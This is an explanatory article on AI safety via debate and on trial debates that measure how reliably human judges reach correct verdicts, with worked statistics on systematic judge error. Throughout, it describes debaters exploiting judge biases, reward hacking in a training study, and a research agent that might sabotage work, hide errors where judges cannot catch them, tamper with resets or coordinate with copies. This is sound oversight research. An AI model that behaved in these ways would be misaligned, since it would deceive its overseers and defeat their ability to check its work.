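# Trial debates: testing whether human judges of AI debates reach correct verdicts

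## Debate, its human judge, and what trial debates are meant to show

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, a person reads the exchange and decides which of them is right, and that verdict becomes the training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. A trial debate has the same format, but researchers run it as an experiment on the judge, to learn how often the verdicts are right and what leads to wrong ones. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, proposed using such trials as evidence that human judges are good enough for the method to work.

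Something like debate is needed because ordinary human feedback has limits. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and an AI system can learn by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for the person to do but easy to evaluate. For example, few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but people can rate an attempt. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point them out, but its criticisms may also have flaws, as may the criticisms of those criticisms. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by extending this process until two systems attack each other's arguments and the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

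### How the game works

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to maximise its own probability of winning.

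The judge also needs an instruction, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. After training, the system can answer a user's question without a debate, as in step 2.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped reading here would side with him. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer and sure of Alaska after Alice's objection. The debate therefore ends when one debater no longer expects a further statement to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels confident.

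The exchange leaves out much of what could be said, such as Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. Alice also may not switch her answer to Hawaii halfway through, because switching would admit that the objection to her old answer was good, and she would lose. All the possible arguments and counterarguments about a question form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. The hope is that two strong opponents will choose the path that matters. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur who watches one game of Go between two professionals and learns which of them is probably stronger, without being able to evaluate the moves.

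The argument can be stated mathematically. Suppose the judge is a fast algorithm H, and write H(q, x, y) = 1 when the judge sides with Alice after reading the question q, her statement x and Bob's reply y. With perfect play, Alice wins a two-statement debate exactly when there is some x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further statement adds another "there is some" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks one system's answer, with no opponent, can handle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

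A debate over a count of prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is false, at least one of the two smaller counts must be false too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until they disagree about a single number. The judge checks that the counts add up and tests that one number for primality, though counting all the primes directly would be infeasible.

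This theorem assumes a judge that executes its algorithm without mistakes, which no person does. With human judges, the scheme also needs what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that a debater will find lying harder than exposing an opponent's lie. If the claim holds, they hope both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, at least once training reaches an equilibrium (a point where neither gains by changing strategy). They present the claim as an empirical one that may be true in some settings and false in others.

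The case for debate is that a lie has to fit all the surrounding facts. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, describes an informal game in which two people look at a photograph that the judge cannot see. One argues that it shows a cat and the other that it shows a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a certain small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. The liar says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that there should then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another explanation. Honest players tended to win, even though the organisers usually gave the liar time to think by limiting how fast the judge could ask for information.

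Irving and colleagues also ran a small formal experiment with an image classifier as a model judge (an AI model that gives the verdict in a person's place). The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater each declared a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images. This result supports the central claim for one artificial judge and one simple task, but it provides very little evidence about human judges.

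### Why everything rests on the judge

None of the five steps refers to the correct answer. A debater is rewarded when the judge decides it is right, so the truth can influence training only through the verdict. Training favours honesty when verdicts tend to be correct, but if the judge repeatedly falls for the same kind of argument, training favours that kind of argument.

The digit experiment already contained a small case of debaters finding a judge's weak spots. The classifier's mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits when the pixels were random, but when debaters chose the pixels, their successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

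Modern language models do the same under training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the model argued alone, its reward went up while its accuracy went down, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding an opponent kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, but the researchers first had to impose word limits on the opponent. In early runs without them, the opponent exploited the judge's tendency to side with the longer text. Its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem.

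Kenton and colleagues could see all this because they had the correct answers, which they used for measurement and deliberately kept out of debate training. Outside an experiment, a developer who had the correct answers would reward the model for matching them and would not need a judge. Debate is for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Bad verdicts are also hardest to notice on those questions, so developers need some reason to trust the judge before they rely on the verdicts.

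In 2018 there were few such grounds. OpenAI conceded that humans "might simply be poor judges", either because they cannot decide even the simplest disputed facts well or because they believe what they want to believe. Irving and colleagues worried especially about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They proposed several ideas for experiments: several judges might do better than one, some people might judge better than others, training might help, and it might be enough to know which questions people cannot judge with confidence.

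### The safety case and the place of trial debates in it

The 2025 paper gives those experiments a specific role in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues write theirs in a standard notation with four main parts. A claim is a statement that the developer has to defend, such as "this bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry". Evidence is the information offered to support the claim, such as a load test. An argument explains why the test is enough to justify the claim. A defeater is a possible fact that would make the evidence invalid or insufficient. For example, the engineers may have run the test in summer, and the steel may turn brittle in hard frost. Whoever presents the case should say what they have done about each defeater, or why it is no cause for concern.

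Large claims are usually split into smaller ones before any evidence is presented. In the sketch, the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The argument for its safety makes four key claims. The first is that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. The second is that an agent that plays the game well is mostly honest, by which Buhl and colleagues mean that it mostly gives correct answers. The third is that the agent stays mostly honest in use because training continues. The fourth is that the setting can tolerate the few errors that remain.

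Trial debates support the claim about honesty indirectly, several levels down in the argument. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which would lay out every possible argument and counterargument about a question and ask a judge to rule at the end of every branch. M would take far too much work to run. They hope that M would give true answers and that debate reaches nearly the same answers with a tiny fraction of the work. The lower levels of the argument are as follows.

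- For the agent to be mostly honest, its answers must match those of M, or of a slightly disturbed version of M, and those answers must be true for most tasks.
- For M's answers to be true, three things must hold. Branching argument must be a good way to find the truth, the verdicts that go into M must be accurate, and small disturbances must not change the outcome.
- For the verdicts to be accurate, human judgement must have "bounded systematic error with respect to reality".
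- The proposed evidence for this bound on human error is trial debates.

The word "systematic" excludes random mistakes, which should average out over training, unlike errors that recur on the same kind of question. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a companion post from UK AISI, offers one precise definition of "bounded": the judges are wrong on at most a given fraction of questions drawn from a stated distribution.

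In the sketch, the agent trains on the verdicts of a model that imitates human judges, because people do not have time to judge every debate. That the model imitates them faithfully is a separate claim with its own evidence. The main worry about this claim is that the model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say.

Few other parts of the argument could make up for bad judges. If people share an error about a kind of question, M has the same error, and a debate that reproduces M perfectly will too. Better training does not help. Buhl and colleagues want guarantees that the agent has tried every strategy that might earn a high reward, but they note that such guarantees are much less useful when the reward is unreliable. They also plan to hold several debates about each research paper the agent produces and accept the paper only if it passes every one. This catches mistakes that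 vary from judge to judge, but not mistakes that every judge makes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, similarly read the sketch as an argument that depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward signal.

### Two checks and three defeaters

Although much depends on trial debates, Buhl and colleagues spend only four sentences on them. They propose one check for verifiable domains, such as mathematics, where someone can establish the answer independently of the judge, and another for non-verifiable domains, where no one can do so when the judge has to decide.

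In a verifiable domain, researchers compare verdicts with the ground truth, the correct answer that the experimenter knows by other means. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this outside mathematics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study with 507 human participants. Those who answered the same question before and after reading a debate on it went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct.

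In a non-verifiable domain, researchers can at least check whether judgements look roughly reasonable and whether they show known biases. A known bias is a documented tendency to respond to something that has no bearing on the right answer, such as the length of a speech. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for several of these biases in 369 people who judged debates about detective stories. They found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. Because the stories had known culprits, they could test the effect both when the right side used the rhetoric and when the wrong side did.

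Comparing verdicts with the truth is a much stronger check than searching for biases. The comparison yields an error rate, which is the kind of quantity needed to support the claim about bounded error. A search for biases can reveal that judges are unreliable, but if it finds nothing, it shows only that the judges withstood the biases the researchers tested for.

Buhl and colleagues attach three defeaters to the evidence from trial debates.

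- Accuracy in verifiable domains may not generalise to non-verifiable ones. People who judge debates about mathematics well might judge debates about research strategy badly.
- Judges may have biases that nobody is aware of, and a check for known biases would pass over them.
- Nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough. Even a trial that measured the error exactly would leave open whether the result was good news.

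Each of these problems could leave the claim about human judges unsupported even if a trial went well. Buhl and colleagues do not claim to have solved them. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case, but they are "tentatively optimistic" that it can improve. They mention better tools for judges, better choices about the number and kind of judges, and rules that let a debater block claims on which people are likely to make systematic errors.

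### What "non-verifiable" means here

In the sketch, Buhl and colleagues restrict the non-verifiable questions to conceptual and empirical ones about AI research and development, and exclude any that involve value judgements, such as ethical questions. One of their examples asks how a certain piece of software that operates a computer should store context for reuse. Another asks the agent to improve a method for making parts of a neural network specialise, so that removing a part removes what it has learned. They expect such tasks to take a person between five and fifteen days. They chose this restriction partly because they expect people to be less biased on these questions than on others. Moral and emotional bias should matter less, they think, though cognitive biases and failures of reasoning will remain.

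Questions like these have correct answers, but nobody has them when the judge must decide. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a call for research on human supervision, likewise assumes that the quality of an AI system's output can be known in theory, even where no one can discern it at the time. A commenter on the forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* distinguishes questions whose ground truth takes a lot of computation to find from questions, including ethical ones, that have no ground truth and call for deliberation about what we want. Trial debates as Buhl and colleagues conceive them concern the first kind. For a question with no ground truth, it is hard to say what "error with respect to reality" would mean.

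*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include three of the sketch's four, describes the difficult research questions more closely. It contrasts crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone is not a problem, since people easily recognise a picture of a bus even though it is hard to specify what makes it one. The worrying tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and the paper finds many of these in the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. A panel of eminent physicists judging a debate about the aether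 in 1880 would probably have reached the wrong verdict, and nobody at the time could have corrected them.

In AI safety research, one such task is to decide what a test on one system shows about another. Researchers cannot put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on smaller models, and then have to judge how much the results show about the system that worries them. They must also combine evidence that is not independent. Ten experiments that share one mistaken assumption can look like ten confirmations. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that a debate explores one line of evidence, while many judgements require weighing several together. Bowkis and colleagues still count this difficulty among the reasons why debate may not work for this kind of research. A trial debate about a mathematical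 proof would not normally test whether a judge can weigh conflicting evidence, since a proof fails if a single step fails.

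## Systematic error, and how much of it can be tolerated

Buhl and colleagues ask for a bound only on systematic error. To tell whether an error is systematic or random, one has to ask whether other people judging the same debate would make it too.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose one debater defends the true answer to a question q and the other defends a false one, and let e(q) be the probability that a judge picked from the available pool gives the wrong verdict. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models human judges similarly, as a function that returns a distribution over answers, because people do not always give the same answer. If e(q) is below one half, the errors on q are random, and most verdicts will be right once there are enough independent ones. If e(q) is above one half, the error is systematic, and collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong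 answer look more certain.

The difference matters because the two kinds of error affect the reward differently. Suppose the winner of a debate earns one point and the loser nothing. (Subtracting half a point from both scores makes the game zero-sum without affecting the comparison below.) If the judge errs with probability p, the honest debater earns 1 − p on average and the liar earns p, so the honest debater's advantage is 1 − 2p. That advantage is 0.6 points at p = 0.2 and 0.1 points at p = 0.45. A developer would need over fifty times as many verdicts to detect the smaller advantage, but the reward would still favour honesty on average.

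If more than half of the judges fall for the false answer, lying scores higher than honesty. If nine in ten do, lying scores an average of 0.8 points more, and training teaches the system to give the false answer.

This calculation applies separately to each kind of question the debaters can tell apart. Training can therefore go wrong on some kinds even when the average over all of them looks acceptable.

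### Two judges who both score 80 per cent

Suppose two judges, Rosa and Sam, each judge debates on the same 1,000 questions. Rosa has a 20 per cent chance of getting any question wrong, whatever its subject. Sam always gets the same 200 questions wrong and the other 800 right. Both score about 80 per cent.

If a developer trains a system on Rosa's verdicts, an honest answer scores on average 0.6 of a point more than a lie on every question. Given enough debates, the system can learn to answer all 1,000 questions correctly and become more accurate than Rosa. With Sam's verdicts, an honest answer scores a full point more than a lie on 800 questions and a full point less on the other 200. The system learns the 800 right answers and the 200 wrong ones equally quickly, because Sam always judges the same question the same way.

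Rosa and Sam can't be distinguished by their accuracy or by the average reward for honesty, which is 0.6 for both (for Sam, 0.8 minus 0.2). Having them judge every debate twice would reveal the difference, because Rosa would repeat only about 40 of her 200 mistakes and Sam would repeat all of his, but people remember their earlier verdicts. Whether other people are wrong on the same questions as Sam also matters more than whether he is consistent. If everyone is wrong about a different 200 questions, the errors cancel when training draws on many people. A trial therefore needs several people to judge each debate, and the researchers need to report how the errors cluster by question.

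A majority vote among several judges is the obvious remedy for one judge's mistakes. The table gives the expected number of wrong verdicts on the 1,000 questions for panels whose members err independently, like Rosa, and for panels whose members all make Sam's 200 errors.

| People on the panel | Wrong verdicts, judges like Rosa | Wrong verdicts, judges like Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 104 | 200 |
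| 5 | 58 | 200 |
| 9 | 20 | 200 |

Real questions will often lie between these extremes, and voting can then make the verdict less accurate. If 60 per cent of people get a question wrong, the majority of a panel of nine gets it wrong 73 per cent of the time. Only experiments with real panels can show which questions have this problem.

Requiring unanimity, as Buhl and colleagues plan to do for research papers, has a different drawback, since it can reject most true papers. Five judges like Rosa would pass a false paper about 3 times in 10,000, but they would pass a true one only a third of the time. Five judges like Sam would always pass a false paper on one of the 200 questions.

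In its call for research on human supervision, UK AISI considers a model trained on ratings from people who have less expertise than it does. UK AISI asks how to design the process so that the model's outputs end up good despite the raters' "idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, systematic cognitive biases, reasoning flaws, moral blind spots". This list mixes Rosa's errors with Sam's. Other raters may not share one person's odd assumptions or lapses of attention, so pooling should help with those, but the whole panel may share a cognitive bias or a moral blind spot.

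UK AISI suggests testing several remedies, including pooling raters' answers, weighting them by confidence, letting raters talk before they decide, and giving them more time. Confidence weighting would help if raters felt less sure when they were wrong. It would make the result worse on questions where the majority is wrong and more confident than the minority.

### How low is low enough

How much systematic error is tolerable depends on what the system does and how many mistakes it would take to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues do not specify an acceptable level, but another part of their safety case provides most of what is needed to set one.

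Their research agent works in a sealed datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. For each such run, the calculation needs three quantities:

- ε, the fraction of the agent's actions that are wrong;
- n, the number of actions it takes;
- Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could add up to successful sabotage.

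Since nobody can tell where the verdicts fail, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if an adversary had chosen it to do the most damage. The deployment is safe if a run is very unlikely to contain Z errors.

They give no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. A run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1 per cent, and 30 or more errors in a run cause harm. A run then contains 10 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million. At two runs a day, a developer could expect to wait several thousand years for a harmful run.

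The margin is smaller than it looks. If the error rate is 2 per cent, the chance of harm rises to about one in fifty, and the developer could expect trouble within a month. At 3 per cent, the chance is roughly even. The harm threshold, Z, matters as much, and Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent may become more capable during deployment and need fewer bad actions to do damage. If Z falls from 30 to 15, the original 1 per cent error rate gives a chance of about one in twelve. They also say it is unclear what should count as an action inside the datacentre, which makes both n and Z hard to determine.

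All these figures assume that errors are independent. If they are not, an average of 10 errors per run means only that at most a third of runs can contain 30 or more. In 100 runs, for example, 33 could contain 30 errors each and the rest almost none, and the overall error rate would still be 1 per cent. Coordination could therefore raise the chance of 30 or more errors in a run from one in five million to as much as one in three.

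Systematic error makes such clustering likely, because if judges are wrong about one kind of question, a run that consists mainly of such questions may be wrong throughout. Buhl and colleagues worry most about an agent that deliberately saves its bad actions for situations where judges cannot catch them.

Errors could also add up across runs, since three runs with 10 errors each would together reach the threshold. The developers reset the datacentre to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues concede that the agent might tamper with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without exchanging messages, because they reason alike.

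The ε in this calculation is the error rate of the agent in use, which can differ from the judges' error rate. Rosa and Sam are both wrong 20 per cent of the time, but Rosa could in principle train an agent that is never wrong, while an agent trained by Sam would learn Sam's errors. The share of questions on which most judges are wrong must therefore stay below 1 per cent. It should be well below, because imperfect training and changes during deployment add errors, and recursion can add more.

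### How one wrong verdict spreads

In a recursive debate, such as the one over prime numbers, the debaters repeatedly split a claim into sub-claims and pursue one of them. They rarely need the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the argument, provided a debater can write the argument out in full.

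*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits (yes-or-no digits) the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge reads the pointer and checks that one step. For an input of a million bits, the judge reads about 20, because 20 bits are enough to identify one of a million locations. The paper leaves open how this number changes when some of the steps are human judgements.

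Deciding a debate by a single human verdict saves time, but if that verdict is wrong, the outcome of the debate is wrong too, because there are no other verdicts to offset the mistake.

How far an error in a sub-claim can spread depends on how the sub-claims support the claim above them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI researcher, Alice, who defends a statistical assumption by appealing to the literature. Suppose the assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. A majority is 50, so if her overall claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be incorrect or fail to support the assumption. If her opponent, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding such a paper.

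If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support her, a single bad paper may make her claim false, and Bob's chance of finding it drops to one in 50. In a proof with 99 steps, where every step must hold, his chance of finding a single bad step drops to one in 99. Li and colleagues express this fragility as ρ, the inverse of Bob's chance when he samples as well as he can. ρ is about 4 for the two-thirds majority, 50 for the bare majority and 99 for the proof.

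The same number limits how errors grow. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines an argument as ρ-stable if, for every ε, the overall answer is wrong with probability at most ρε when each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This limit applies however the errors are correlated, so it covers systematic errors. With ρ = 4, a 1 per cent error rate at the bottom can become 4 per cent one level up, 16 per cent at the next and 64 per cent at the third.

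Those are worst cases, and random errors do far less damage. M is the imaginary procedure that collects a verdict at the end of every branch. If M has three levels, and every claim rests on 99 sub-claims of which 66 point the right way, it collects 970,299 verdicts. If judges like Rosa get a random fifth of them wrong, fewer than 1 per cent of the claims one level up are wrong, and the claim at the top is almost certain to be right.

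Now suppose that the judges make only 4,913 errors, about 0.5 per cent, but all in the places where they do the most damage. Seventeen errors overturn a claim one level up, 17 × 17 overturn a claim at the level above that, and 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 overturn the claim at the top. The procedure therefore fails at a systematic error rate of 0.5 per cent, although it tolerates a random error rate of 20 per cent.

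A debate samples only part of this tree. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob picks a sub-claim at random at each level, using probabilities suited to the structure of the argument. With three levels, each run has at least a one in 64 chance of catching a lie, so 300 runs catch it about 99 per cent of the time. Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument is too fragile.

The theorem defines human judgement as correct, so its judge never errs. If the judge instead errs at random with probability p, an honest Alice loses a fraction p of the runs, while a lying Alice loses at least p + (1 − 2p)/64. The advantage of honesty is the same 1 − 2p as before, divided by 64. Random errors average out over enough runs, but a deep debate can need a great many. With a 1 per cent error rate, the two Alices lose 1 and 2.5 per cent of runs, and roughly 800 runs are enough to tell them apart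 with 95 per cent confidence. With Rosa's 20 per cent error rate, they lose 20 and 20.9 per cent, and telling them apart takes roughly 20,000 runs.

### What stability costs

Buhl and colleagues built their safety case around prover-estimator debate, which also relies on stability. It is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Beth Barnes explained in *Debate update* that these are difficult to deal with because almost any step someone checks will be correct. In the new protocol, Alice (the prover) proposes sub-claims and Bob (the estimator) only has to say how probable each one is. Alice scores by picking a sub-claim that Bob has misjudged and saying whether his estimate is too high or too low. She cannot do this reliably if she does not know where the flaw in her own argument is.

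The main theorem in the original 2025 preprint had an error, which came from the definition of stability. Three researchers who found and fixed it joined as authors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The theorem's conditions are still strict. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it guarantees answers that are more than 95 per cent correct only if the debaters' argument is unstable on at most one question in 25,600 and their knowledge falls short equally rarely. An agent that was wrong 5 per cent of the time would far exceed the tolerance in the earlier example.

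Instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because an honest Bob can still beat a false argument. However, true claims also lose if the only arguments for them are fragile. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for the Alignment Forum, Barnes observed that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

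The verdicts of trial debates are easiest to check in mathematics, but mathematical proofs have the structure that this protocol rejects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use a proof checker for mathematical claims and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Their proof uses a majority-vote construction that goes back to John von Neumann. Someone must then decide whether the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell. Nobody yet knows how often stable arguments exist in practice. UK AISI has called for experiments that make small changes to what people see in a debate and measure how much the outcome changes.

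### Tolerating a fraction of wrong answers

The 2023 theorem on doubly-efficient debate allows human answers to vary at random, but it treats each answer as an independent draw. It also assumes that a small change in the probabilities of the judge's answers changes the probability of the result by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements needed grows with K squared and does not depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be large. At K = 1, the protocol's sampling formula gives about 20 million judgements of a single step, because the protocol has to estimate, to within a fraction of a per cent, the share of people who would agree. The paper leaves open whether debate can also cope with a judge who is simply wrong on some subset of questions.

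*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a partial answer for a different method, in which a single AI system proves its claim to a verifier without an opponent. The authors consider calculations whose result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human answers is wrong, wherever the errors fall. One of their protocols verifies such a calculation with a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε. They argue that this robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer would mean little. They suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. That works for Rosa's errors, but it fails if every phrasing misleads every member of the panel, because the extra answers are then wrong too.

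Irving's proposal in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* deals more directly with errors that nobody can locate. One debater, Bob, chooses a rule that flags at most a fraction ε of the questions, and he may replace the judge's answers to those questions with any he likes. The other debater, Alice, can then win only with an argument that would hold up even if the judge were wrong on any such fraction of questions. Irving states this result for debaters with unlimited computing power and is unsure how much of it carries over to realistic ones.

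The harder problem is deciding which set of questions ε should be measured on. People might be wrong about 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer almost every debate to questions in that 1 per cent, and the judge would then nearly always be wrong. Irving notes that developers can at least see which questions trained debaters put to the judge. An error rate measured on those questions would be much more useful than one measured on questions the experimenters made up.

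A commenter on the post raised the opposite problem. If Bob may overrule the answers to 1 per cent of all possible questions, he can overrule every answer relevant to the debate, because any one topic covers only a tiny share of those questions. Alice could then hardly ever win, even when she is right.

The same commenter asked how an experiment could establish ε for questions without known answers. The reply suggested that a larger, more expert team with more time can sometimes produce better answers to compare with ordinary verdicts. Otherwise, developers could raise the allowance for error until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. As the reply concedes, this second method sets ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe. It would therefore be a weak argument in a safety case that ε is low enough.

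Changing the protocol may not be enough. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Charlie Steiner imagined judges who always find negative-sounding claims improbable. Because Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses among them, he thought she could exploit this bias and leave Bob with no defence. Irving agreed that such a bias could make M itself unsafe. One bias he had in mind was that people in safety research love to be optimistic that a new scheme will work.

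### How many debates a trial needs

Suppose a developer wants a trial to show that judges' error rate is below some tolerable level. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent debates is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a trial of n debates with no errors shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n. A hundred debates without an error give a bound of 3 per cent, and 300 give a bound of 1 per cent. One error among the 300 raises the bound to 1.6 per cent, and getting it back to 1 per cent would take about 470 debates in total, with no further errors.

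The trial needs to bound the share of questions on which most people are wrong, so it should count the panel's verdict on each question. Individual judges don't need to get 300 verdicts right in a row, and few will. A panel of nine judges like Rosa would still get about 6 of 300 questions wrong by chance. With 25 judges per question, such errors nearly disappear, but the trial then needs 7,500 verdicts.

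Reusing questions saves effort, but each verdict adds less information if judges tend to be right or wrong about a question together. Suppose 300 correct verdicts come from 30 questions with 10 judges each. If the judges of each question are always right or wrong together, the trial has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 10 per cent instead of 1. When the correlation is weaker, a standard correction divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of verdicts per question and r is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 300 verdicts are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, which gives a bound of 5.5 per cent.

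Reusing judges has a similar effect. If three people judge 300 different questions without an error, the trial provides strong evidence about those three but little about the people who will supply verdicts later. Finding that three out of three judges are reliable is compatible, at the same 95 per cent confidence, with over 60 per cent of the population being unreliable.

It is hard to run this many debates and make each one good. Barnes would prefer experiments that test whether well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply reach the right answer very reliably. Detecting a statistically significant gain over a baseline takes many examples, she says, so each example has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that the standard should be high. But 30 deep debates with no wrong verdicts would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent.

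## How a trial debate is set up

A trial has to test the right question, however many debates it contains. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) ask whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. This is a harder question than whether honest debaters usually win.

Suppose ten people take turns lying to the same judge in debates. Nine of them always lose, but the tenth has a trick that works 70 per cent of the time. Honest debaters then win 93 per cent of the debates overall, but a system trained on this judge's verdicts could still learn the trick and lie successfully 70 per cent of the time, because training rewards whatever wins.

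Let W(h, l) be the chance that an honest strategy h beats a lying strategy l. A trial measures the average of W over the strategies its debaters used. Irving and Askell want to know W when the honest debater plays the best possible strategy and the liar plays the best reply to it. If that value is above one half, the honest debater wins more often than not. No experiment can try every lie, so even if honest debaters do well in a trial, a better liar might still beat them. A poor result is also ambiguous, because the honest debaters may have argued badly.

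### Nine conditions for a task

Irving and Askell list nine things to look for in a task. The last two are desirable rather than necessary.

1. The experimenters know the true answer. In real use nobody will, but a trial needs something to score the verdicts against.
2. The false answer is plausible, and the judge does not know the right one in advance. Otherwise the honest debater wins however bad the judge is.
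3. The debaters know more than the judge. If they don't, the experimenters may as well ask the judge directly.
4. A full argument for the true answer is too long to fit in the debate. If one debater can write out a complete proof, the opponent makes no difference.
5. The judge can check some facts. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge never will, they cannot usefully debate whether it came up heads.
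6. The liar has no "tells", such as a change of voice or a long pause to invent a story. A judge who relies on these may be helpless against an AI system that lacks them.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically significant result, often for several versions of the debate.
8. The task touches a known human bias, so that researchers can see whether debate reduces or amplifies it.
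9. The task resembles the questions people will want AI systems to answer, in science or ethics for example.

Reading-comprehension questions meet most of these conditions. In both *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Both studies used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge helps little with invented stories. In 91 per cent of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

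The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and the two debaters together could quote at most 500 characters in a round, or 1.8 per cent of an average story. The software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could check whether a quotation was real. It also held back each speech until both debaters had finished, because liars often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away.

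Even so, the answer key was not fully reliable. Michael and colleagues' debaters later rated the official answer as completely arguable 10 per cent of the time and as wrong 3 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that the best achievable score was about 92.5 per cent. A trial with such an unreliable key cannot show that judges are wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of questions.

The conditions also conflict with one another. The question must be hard enough to mislead the judge but easy enough for the experimenters to be sure of the answer. People tend to disagree about questions that provoke ethical bias, so an agreed answer is harder to find. A question that tests for bias can also leave the dishonest debater without a plausible argument. For example, psychologists study how people choose between a guaranteed $2 and a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.4 and $3 otherwise. On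 average the gamble pays 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = $2.20, so an honest debater can prove in one line that it is worth more.

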